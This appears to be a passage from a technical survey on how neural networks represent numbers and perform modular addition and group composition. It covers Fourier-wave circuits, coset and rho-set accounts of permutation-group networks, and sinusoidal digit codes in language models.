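The Chinese remainder theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, such as 15 = 3 × 5. The remainders after division by 3 and by 5 then determine a number from 0 to 14, so one can add modulo 15 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. For 8 + 11, the remainders modulo 3 are 2 and 2, which add up to 1 modulo 3. The remainders modulo 5 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The only number from 0 to 14 with remainder 1 modulo 3 and remainder 4 modulo 5 is 4, which is also the remainder of 19 after division by 15.

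Each list is a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup (here the multiples of 3 or of 5). Waves can pick out cosets. With modulus 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value at every number in a coset of the multiples of 3.

A prime modulus has no factors to use, but a wave is still high on some numbers and low on the rest. In the earlier example with modulus 13, the circle with $k=1$ gives its highest scores to 2, 3 and 4, and the circle with $k=5$ to 8, 3 and 11. Only 3 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call each of these sets an approximate coset. Its members are within a few equal steps of the centre, and each step moves the wave by only $1/n$ of a turn. For $k=5$ the step is 8, because 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13.

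To test this, they fitted waves to the neurons of MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. They then replaced the neurons with the fitted waves, and counted a setting as a success only if all ten networks trained with it kept 100% accuracy. Over much of the grid, MLPs succeeded when every layer used only sums of waves in $a$ and waves in $b$. In transformers, these sums were enough only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in $a+b$.

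McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus $n$, for moduli up to 4,999 in MLPs and 4,013 in transformers. Their formula for the number needed reduces to $\ln n$ if the correct answer must have a 50% chance of leading every other answer by about 16% of its own score. For modulus 113 that is 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five. The derivation relies on an approximation that is poor for waves far from their peak, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, so the close match may be partly luck.

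Theorists had described networks that use all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies, while transformers use a handful. McCracken and colleagues showed that a one-layer MLP without trainable embeddings learns all of them, and that adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer cuts the number sharply, though they don't know why. They also explained why Zhong and colleagues had found embeddings that don't form circles. The plots combined two directions that carry different frequencies, which traces a more complicated curve.

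The link to the remainder theorem is looser. As McCracken and colleagues say in their proof, any neuron that computes a wave is active on an approximate coset, so the claim adds little to the finding that neurons compute waves. The exact theorem gives no decomposition for a prime modulus. The best evidence for a connection comes from 5,000 networks trained with modulus 66, which learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others. But networks with composite moduli often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't fit the factors.

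### Why training favours waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the waves from a general property of training. The margin on one example is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any example. Larger weights give larger margins, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem shows that the network that minimises the training objective also has the largest possible margin for the total size of its weights, when the penalty on weights is vanishingly small. Morwani and colleagues therefore asked which weights achieve that margin.

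In a network with one hidden layer where each neuron squares the sum of its inputs, a neuron adds $(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$ to the logit of $c$. On average over all pairs $(a,b)$, only the cross term $2u_a v_b w_c$ helps separate the correct answer from the others. The average contribution of this term is a sum over frequencies, and each frequency contributes the product of its amplitudes in $u$, $v$ and $w$. If the neuron's weight norm is limited, this sum is largest when all the weight is at one frequency. Dividing the weight equally between two frequencies shrinks each amplitude by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and each product by $2\sqrt2$, so the two products add up to only 71% of what a single frequency gives.

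The theorem covers networks with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, trained on every pair of inputs. In any maximum-margin solution, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. Other weights that are not sparse in frequency can also give the correct answer for every pair, but with a smaller margin.

The theorem measures the size of the weights by summing the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas weight decay sums the squares. Morwani and colleagues still found single-frequency neurons in a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay. But the theorem's prediction that every frequency appears is wrong for transformers, so the argument is better at explaining why neurons compute waves than how many frequencies a network keeps.

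Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the result to sums of $k$ numbers, using neurons that raise their input to the power $k$. Their theorem requires $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ neurons, a number that quadruples with each additional input, though they note that fewer might be enough. They tested four inputs modulo 47 with the required 2,944 neurons. Almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. Grokking became weaker as the number of inputs grew.

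A margin argument identifies the best solution but doesn't show whether gradient descent reaches it. One possible explanation of how it could is the lottery among frequencies that He and colleagues proposed. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers another for a two-layer network with squaring neurons, in which the Fourier features emerge one after another. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) limits all such explanations by presenting a one-neuron network that training doesn't drive to a single frequency. This is consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, which requires many neurons, but it means the dynamics alone don't force each neuron to specialise.

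### A recurrent network

Transformers and MLPs process both numbers at once. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single hidden state, so it could plausibly have learned a different circuit. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on addition modulo 113 and found the same six frequencies in its embeddings, hidden states and output weights. The final state matched a combination of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ to within 2% for every frequency.

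Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three cut it to 87.3%, removing four to 28.3%, and removing all six to chance. So the network depends on these waves, with some redundancy. Rangamani calls this mechanism Fourier multiplication, but the experiments only show the waves at the input and output, not how the hidden state forms the products.

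### What counts as the same algorithm

McCracken and colleagues suggest that earlier papers disagreed because they described networks at different levels. They borrow three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physical parts carry it out. They place the approximate remainder theorem at the level of the problem. That level seems too high, since every network that adds correctly solves the same problem, including one that has memorised all the answers.

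The transformers, MLPs and recurrent network discussed so far all represent numbers as waves at several frequencies, and combine the frequencies so that only the correct answer scores well on all of them. In this sense, most of the networks share an algorithm. They differ in how they get from waves in $a$ and $b$ to waves in $a+b$, and these differences determine which pairs have weak logits and which ones fail when a circle is missing.

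An interchange intervention would distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. A researcher could copy the output of attention from a run on 5 + 11 into a run on 9 + 7, both of which equal 3 modulo 13. If attention has already computed the Clock's point for the sum, the two outputs are the same and the logits shouldn't change. If it has computed the Pizza's midpoint, the logits from the circle with $k=1$ should shrink to about a seventh of their size. The approximate remainder account is compatible with either result.

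## From addition to other groups

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. Modulo 113, adding 0 changes nothing, and adding 108 undoes adding 5. Groups describe symmetries of all kinds, and in many groups the result depends on the order in which two elements are combined. Other groups offer a first test of whether the findings on modular addition extend to more abstract mathematics.

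Permutations, the rearrangements of a row of objects, also form groups, but the order in which they are combined can change the result. With the cards A B C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, while swapping the last two and then the first two gives C A B. $S_n$ is the group of all permutations of $n$ objects. $S_5$ has 120 elements, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine. Below, $xy$ means doing $y$ first, then $x$.

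A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave card A in first place. Its five cosets, or shifted copies, sort the 120 permutations by where card A ends up if the shift is applied after the subgroup's permutations, or by which card ends up in first place if the shift is applied before them. The 60 even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, form another subgroup, whose only other coset contains the odd permutations.

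A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each element $x$ so that $\rho(xy) = \rho(x)\rho(y)$. The sign representation of $S_5$ uses 1×1 matrices, +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Another representation uses 5×5 matrices that rearrange the coordinates of a vector. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so they split into a 1×1 block and a 4×4 block. The 4×4 matrices don't split further, so they form an irreducible representation, called the standard representation.

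The sine and cosine of one frequency also form an irreducible representation. Addition modulo $n$ is a cyclic group, and one can represent the number $a$ by a rotation through $w_k a$, its angle on the Clock's circle:

$$\rho_k(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos w_k a & -\sin w_k a \\ \sin w_k a & \cos w_k a \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrices for $a$ and $b$ gives the matrix for $a+b$, by the same angle-addition identities that the Clock uses. If any of the rotations is not a whole or half turn, it moves every line through the origin, so the matrices don't split into smaller blocks of real numbers.

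### Multiplying matrices and taking a trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use the same algorithm for every finite group. The embeddings turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, the neurons multiply them, and the output weights score each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

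where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is what remains when $c = ab$. For rotations it equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

In the standard representation of $S_5$, a permutation's trace is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus 1. A candidate's score is therefore the number of places where it agrees with the correct answer, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and no other candidate scores more than 2, because two different arrangements must differ in at least two places.

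The first test used an MLP with 128 hidden neurons, trained on $S_5$. Seven neurons carried the sign representation, 119 carried the standard one, and two never fired. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the 120 logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the test loss by 70%. The product $\rho(ab)$ accounted for 11% of the variance in the standard neurons, and most of the rest came from $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately. But only the product affected the answer. Removing the product's standard component raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from guessing uniformly, while removing the other components had no effect.

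Chughtai and colleagues then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, $S_5$, $S_6$, and the even permutations of five objects. On average, the representations a network had learned explained at least 93% of the variance in its embedding and unembedding weights. Keeping only the terms the algorithm requires lowered the loss for all three permutation groups. It raised the loss for modular addition, from 0.0000002 to 0.26 in the transformers trained modulo 118, so the algorithm seems to leave out something those networks use.

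### Weak and strong universality

The experiment was meant to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share general principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily.

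They concluded that only the weak version holds. All the networks appeared to use the same algorithm, but with different representations. Across 50 runs on $S_5$, most networks learned the sign and standard representations. Some learned others, including five-dimensional ones, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters. The networks learned the sign representation first, but didn't learn the rest in order of dimension.

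Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn lower-dimensional representations more often, but found only a loose trend. They couldn't explain why networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation, even though the other gives a lower loss for weights of the same size.

If weak universality holds, reverse-engineering one network shows what kind of circuit to look for in another, but not which circuit it has. The evidence for weak universality depends on a correct description of the shared algorithm.

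### Coset circuits

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of MLP on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices larger than 1×1. A histogram instead showed a neuron whose input from one of the two permutations was nearly constant on each coset of a 20-element subgroup. So they compared every neuron in 128 $S_5$ networks and 100 $S_6$ networks with every subgroup, 156 for $S_5$ and 1,455 for $S_6$. For most neurons, the variances within the cosets of the best-fitting subgroup added up to less than a millionth of the total variance.

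The simplest of these neurons compute whether a permutation is even or odd. One such neuron receives the sign of $x$ minus the sign of $y$, so it fires only if $x$ is even and $y$ is odd. Another, with the signs reversed, fires only if $x$ is odd and $y$ is even. One of the two therefore fires exactly when $xy$ is odd. Every network had at least two sign neurons.

With other subgroups, knowing which cosets contain $x$ and $y$ isn't enough to determine the coset of $xy$. The networks solve this by using related but different subgroups for the two inputs. Suppose $y$ turns A B C D E into C A E B D, and $x$ then moves the cards in places 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4 into places 1 to 5, which gives A D C E B. A neuron can test whether a given card ends up in a given place by checking whether $y$ puts the card in the position that $x$ moves to that place. Here $y$ puts D in place 5, and $x$ moves the card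 in place 5 to place 2, so D ends up in place 2.

In an example from Stander and colleagues, the weights assign the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron computes the value of the place from which $x$ moves a card to the target, minus the value of the place where $y$ puts the card.

| Card and target place | Input to the neuron | Output after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A in place 1 (correct) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
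| D in place 1 (wrong) | 2 − (−4) = 6 | 6 |
| A in place 2 (wrong) | −4 − 2 = −6 | 0 |

When the neuron fires, the card cannot be in that place, and the output weights lower the logits of all permutations that would put it there. Since ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, the network needs additional neurons with other values, such as the same values with their signs reversed. With enough neurons to cover all 25 combinations of card and place, the logits of all permutations except the correct one are lowered.

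Ablations support this account. In 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit any subgroup had no effect on accuracy, and in the other two accuracy fell to 99% and 98%.

### Why both accounts fitted the evidence

The example neuron has both disputed properties. Its input from $x$ depends only on which place $x$ fills the target from, so it is constant on cosets. Any function of that place is also a weighted sum of entries of the 5×5 permutation matrix. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 average to zero, so the 1×1 block contributes nothing. The function therefore lies entirely within the standard representation, and Chughtai and colleagues would call this a standard neuron.

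The logits don't settle the matter either. If every firing neuron lowered the logits equally, a candidate would lose one point for each place where it differed from the correct answer. Its score would then equal the trace of the standard representation minus 4. Stander and colleagues prove a more general connection between traces and the number of cosets that a candidate shares with the correct answer.

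They did make one observation that favours cosets more clearly. The output weights of neurons concentrated on the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that used different subgroups of the same type, and often the same representation, the average was −0.2%. So the networks' neurons are grouped more finely than by representation.

Their interventions were weaker evidence of coset use than they seemed. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated them on networks trained on addition modulo 53, which can't be using exact cosets because 53 is prime. The accuracies still changed in much the same way.

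| Intervention | $S_5$ | Addition modulo 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues had argued that the matrix account doesn't predict the success of the absolute value, but this success isn't specific evidence for cosets either.

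### The ρ-set circuit

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain how the neurons work together. Their account uses a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ permute. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For $S_4$, it consists of the corners of a tetrahedron, which they recovered directly from a network's weights.

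Each neuron uses two vectors $b$ and $b'$ from the ρ-set, and a third vector $a$. Apart from scaling, its weights are

$$\text{from } x:\ b^\top\rho(x)\,a \qquad \text{from } y:\ -a^\top\rho(y)\,b' \qquad \text{to } z:\ -b^\top\rho(z)\,b'$$

where $z$ is the candidate answer. In the card example, $b$ corresponds to the target place, $b'$ to the card, and $a$ supplies the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Wu and colleagues prove that a function is both constant on cosets and built from a single irreducible representation exactly when it has the form of these input weights.

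They also found that all neurons using a given representation share nearly the same $a$, and that every pair $(b, b')$ from a ρ-set appears with the same total weight. These two regularities explain how the circuit works despite ReLU. For example, the wrong candidate D A C E B produces an input of 6 for D in place 1, −6 for A in place 2, and 0 for the other three places. With shared values, the five inputs for any candidate add up to zero. If the candidate is wrong, some inputs are nonzero, so at least one is positive and lowers the candidate's logit. Twenty-five neurons are therefore enough, and the circuit doesn't need a second set with reversed signs.

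Adding up the neurons gives

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'} b^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b-b')\big]$$

The score for a candidate answer $z$ depends on $z$ and the inputs $x$ and $y$ only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity when $z = xy$. So the correct answer outscores the runner-up by the same margin for every pair of inputs.

This account also explains why networks learned the two four-dimensional representations at different rates. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for its sign-multiplied version, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest ρ-set correctly predicts which representations the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiment learned more often, while dimension does not.

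### Proving a bound on accuracy

To test how complete their explanation was, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a lower bound on the share of inputs a network gets right. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a description of its circuits, and builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly. The program computes the margin by which the correct answer leads in the idealised network. This margin is the same for every input, so the program only needs to check one input pair. For each input, it then bounds how far the real logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right on that input. If the description is false, the lower bound is still valid, but it will be low.

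Running the network on all 14,400 pairs is also feasible and took 2.20 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for the proof. The purpose of the shortcut is to show that the explanation captures enough of the network to make most of the checking unnecessary.

Across 100 networks trained on $S_5$, all with essentially perfect accuracy, the average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about as many. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found 45 networks that departed from the ρ-set account. In some, $a$ varied between neurons, and these networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs $(b, b')$ were missing. The remaining 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%, but Wu and colleagues identified the exceptions by examining failed proofs, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how much they understand.

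A program based on the coset account could guarantee only 0% accuracy for any network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because Stander and colleagues don't specify the neurons' exact values. The program therefore has to use worst-case values, and Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made it too pessimistic. They got no useful guarantee from the matrix account either, since Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

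All 100 networks, including those for which the proof failed, had neurons that were constant on cosets and used single representations. Without the proofs, Wu and colleagues might well have concluded that they understood every network.

### A theorem for every finite group

None of this explains why training leads to irreducible representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom proposed the lottery among frequencies in modular addition, extend that theory to all finite groups. They prove that, starting from random weights, each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different).

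The theorem shows that a neuron's weights within that representation have the form $u^\top\rho(x)v$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed vectors, although in principle they could involve any combination of matrix entries. It also shows that the vectors in the input and output weights match. Wu and colleagues had observed the same structure in trained ReLU networks.

The proof treats training as climbing an energy function. Weights that mix several representations, or that don't reduce to two vectors, can be equilibria, but nearly all such equilibria are saddle points, where a small push in some direction makes the weights move away. Random starting weights lead to a saddle point with probability zero. The remaining cases require starting weights that are exactly balanced between the layers, which also has probability zero.

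The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU.
- The network trains on every pair of elements, so there is no held-out data and no grokking to explain.
- The weights of each neuron keep a fixed length while their directions change, and only afterwards does training adjust the scale of the outputs.
- The logits are small enough to replace the usual loss with a simpler approximation. He and colleagues show that this changes the path of training very little over any fixed period, if the initial scale is small enough, but the theorem describes the limit of infinite time.

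Learning the right representations doesn't guarantee correct answers. He and colleagues prove perfect accuracy only for sufficiently wide networks and for commutative groups (where the order of elements doesn't matter) in which no representation except the trivial one is its own conjugate. Addition modulo an odd number qualifies. In the limit of infinite width, the logit has a peak of height 2 at the correct answer and peaks of height 1 at twice each input. For 9 + 7 modulo 13, the main peak is at 3 and the smaller ones are at 5 and 1. For groups such as $S_5$, perfect accuracy remains an assumption, though He and colleagues confirmed it experimentally for a non-commutative group with 21 elements. It is also unknown which representations training selects in such groups.

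The theorem doesn't predict cosets, because it leaves the vectors $u$ and $v$ free. Wu and colleagues found that in trained networks, some of these vectors come from a small set that the group permutes. This structure may depend on ReLU, or on weight decay, which the theorem omits.

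## How language models encode numbers, and where the periodic code comes from

The networks in the previous sections were trained on a single operation, with a separate token for every number or permutation. Language models learn numbers from ordinary text, and the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines what the network receives. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that early Llama models and Google's PaLM used one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of one, two or three digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models also split numbers into digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models use tokens of up to three digits.

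When a single token can contain several digits, 42 and 43 are separate entries in the vocabulary. Nothing in the architecture indicates that they are neighbours or that 42 ends in 2, so any such structure in their embeddings comes from training. With one token per digit, the network receives the digits separately and has to combine them.

Numbers above 999 need several tokens in either case. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 123456 becomes 123 and 456, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 123,000 in the first number and 1,230,000 in the second. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic when commas forced the grouping to start from the right, though *Tokenization counts* reports a smaller difference for larger models.

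### A circle for each digit

*Successor Heads* (2023) provided an early sign of a decimal code. It describes ten features in language models' token representations, one for each remainder modulo 10. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February" and "twelve". *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) extended the finding from the last digit to every digit.

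Levy and Geva began with the mistakes that Llama 3 8B makes in addition. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. A model that stored each number as an approximate size should more often miss by 1 or 2, so they suspected that Llama stores the digits separately.

For each digit position, they trained a probe to output the cosine and sine of the digit's angle on a circle with ten positions. For 375, the target angles are 108, 252 and 180 degrees. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200, always at the number's last token. On average across layers 3 and up, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit.

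Probes for other bases did much worse. Base 5 came closest, at 67% and 72%. Base 2 scored 16% and 13%, but it needs up to 11 digits, so even probes that read each digit correctly 85% of the time would get 17% of the numbers entirely right. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer comparisons because they need up to four digits, as base 10 does, and they scored at most 12%. Reading the number from a single circle with 2,000 positions, 0.18 degrees apart, gave the right answer less than 1% of the time.

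Some of this accuracy requires no learning. In Mistral 7B the last token is the last digit, and *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that probes can read remainders of this kind well above chance from a language model with random weights. Accuracy on the other digits is stronger evidence of learning, because attention has to bring them to the last position.

The probes also can't distinguish a circle for the tens digit from an ordinary Fourier feature with period 100. On the period-100 circle, the numbers 70 to 79 lie between 252 and 284.4 degrees. If the probe rotates the circle back by 16.2 degrees, they all lie within 16.2 degrees of the target for 7. The boundaries with 6 and 8 are 18 degrees from that target, so the probe reads 7 for all of them. The model may therefore have one circle per digit or circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000.

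To test whether the model uses this code, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changed one digit's position on its circle in layer 3. They reversed the state along the probe's two directions, which moves the digit half a turn, or five steps, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. A similar intervention on a linear code for the number's size succeeded less than 1% of the time.

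The circles therefore have some influence, but most attempts missed the exact target. Levy and Geva also multiplied the reversed components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information leaves the number's position before layer 3. Evidence from newer models is even weaker. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studied how several open models represent a count. The last digit became readable in the second half of the network. With one exception, in gemma-4-26b, the paper classes the digit and periodic features as correlates of the answer rather than causes.

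Language models also encode the size of numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear probe on Mistral 7B recovered the logarithms of numbers almost perfectly on synthetic prompts ($R^2$ above 0.998), but much less well for numbers in scientific papers ($R^2$ of 0.51). *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) concludes that digit structure is real but secondary to size. The logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances between number representations, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits, but this comparison did not test the effect of which digits a number contains. A code for size can coexist with the circles but is too imprecise to replace them, since an error of 1% is enough to confuse 375 with 378.

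### Probes built from sine waves

Like the Clock, a probe can combine several circles to identify a number precisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe on this idea. It gives each candidate number $i$ a fixed list $s_i$ of sines and cosines, and scores it against an embedding $x$ by

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = (W_{\mathrm{out}}\,s_i)\cdot(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x)$$

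where training sets the two matrices. A model has only one embedding for the token 42, so an ordinary classifier that hasn't seen it in training has no way to learn the answer "42". Here, the list $s_{42}$ comes from a formula, so the probe can recognise numbers it has never seen.

Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probe on held-out numbers from 0 to 999, in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. The probe recovered the exact number from the input embedding with nearly perfect accuracy in almost every model, and was more accurate than probes that predict the value or its logarithm directly. When they shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, accuracy fell to zero, so the probe wasn't learning the task by itself.

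OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little regularity and the probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. So accurate addition doesn't require regular waves in the input embeddings, though the model may form them in later layers.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe decoded four tokens incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999). Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is causal evidence, though from only four tokens, that the pattern matters for arithmetic.

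Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the analysis from isolated embeddings to numbers in natural text, such as recipes, legal documents, medical codes and word problems. They also introduced a stricter probe, whose features are each a single sine wave with a learned frequency, phase and amplitude. Across the layers of six models, both sinusoidal probes were more than 80% accurate in all but two cases, and more than 90% accurate in most. Probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on artificial prompts, which most research on arithmetic in language models uses, did not work on natural text.

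A probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except for the first and last. Probes could also recover earlier parts of a long number from its last token. Accuracy was 99% for the part immediately before that token, but it dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

Štefánik and colleagues call these representations almost perfectly universal, partly because all their models share the same 63 strongest frequencies. But they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. When a model was about to make a mistake, they also steered its activations towards the sinusoidal pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, which suggests that later layers can read the pattern. But the steering supplied the answer, so the result doesn't show that an imprecise pattern caused the errors.

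### Spikes without separable digits

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, asked where the periodic code comes from, and found that two different properties had gone under the same name. Let $x_n$ be the embedding of the number $n$, for $n$ from 0 to $N-1$. The Fourier transform measures how strongly the embeddings vary at each frequency $\nu$:

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\,e^{-2\pi i \nu n}$$

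A spike at period $T$ is a peak in $\lVert F_{1/T}\rVert^2$ compared with nearby frequencies. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They call this spectral convergence. (OLMo 2 32B was not among their models.)

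The same spikes appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that round numbers and small integers dominate such text. If every tenth number is unusually common, the Fourier transform of the counts has spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2, among others.

Geometric convergence is a stronger property, meaning that a linear probe can sort the numbers' embeddings by remainder modulo $T$. To compare the two properties, Fu and colleagues trained several models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They used the Llama 3 tokeniser, which has one token for each number from 0 to 999. The probe scores below are Cohen's κ, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

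| Source of the embeddings | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Remainder modulo 2 | Remainder modulo 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a modern recurrent network) | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Token frequencies alone | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer, but a linear probe can't read the last digit from it.

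### Why a spike isn't enough

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about this gap. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$, where $T$ divides $N$.

1. If $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can classify $n \bmod T$ better than chance.
2. However large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings for which no linear probe beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

For the first part, they show that $\Phi_T/N$ equals the spread of the classes' average embeddings around the overall average, so when the power $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the averages coincide. A probe fitted by logistic regression, the kind they use, then cannot succeed, but another linear classifier still might. For example, suppose 0, 2 and 4 sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and 1, 3 and 5 sit at 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average 0, but a cut at 0 still sorts four of the six numbers correctly into even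 and odd.

A one-coordinate code illustrates the second part. If $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, the code places $n$ at $r + Bm$. With $B = 0.01$, the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 8 lie between 8 and 8.99, and those that end in 9 lie between 9 and 9.99. The ranges for different last digits don't overlap, and a linear probe can read all ten digits.

With $B = 1$, the numbers 19 and 28 land on the same point, because 9 + 1 = 8 + 2. The thousand numbers share 109 points, and the numbers at any one point all have different last digits. Any classifier that predicts the last digit from the point, linear or not, can therefore be right about at most one number per point, or 10.9% of the total.

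The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases. Numbers ending in $r$ have an average position of $r + 49.5B$, so the averages for consecutive digits are 1 apart for any $B$. Both cases also show a clear spike. With $B = 1$, the power at period 10 is about 100 times that at the neighbouring frequencies.

Fu and colleagues use a larger $B$ in their proof, which puts the numbers in their usual order along the line. With $B = 10$, the code is $n$ itself. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten intervals, which again limits it to 10.9%. A plain number line has no period, so this version has no visible spike, and $B = 1$ better illustrates the point about spikes.

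What matters for a linear probe is how far apart the classes are compared with the spread inside each class. If $S_B$ and $S_W$ are the matrices that describe these two spreads, the best single direction $v$ achieves the ratio

$$\max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v}$$

At period 10, this ratio is about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer.

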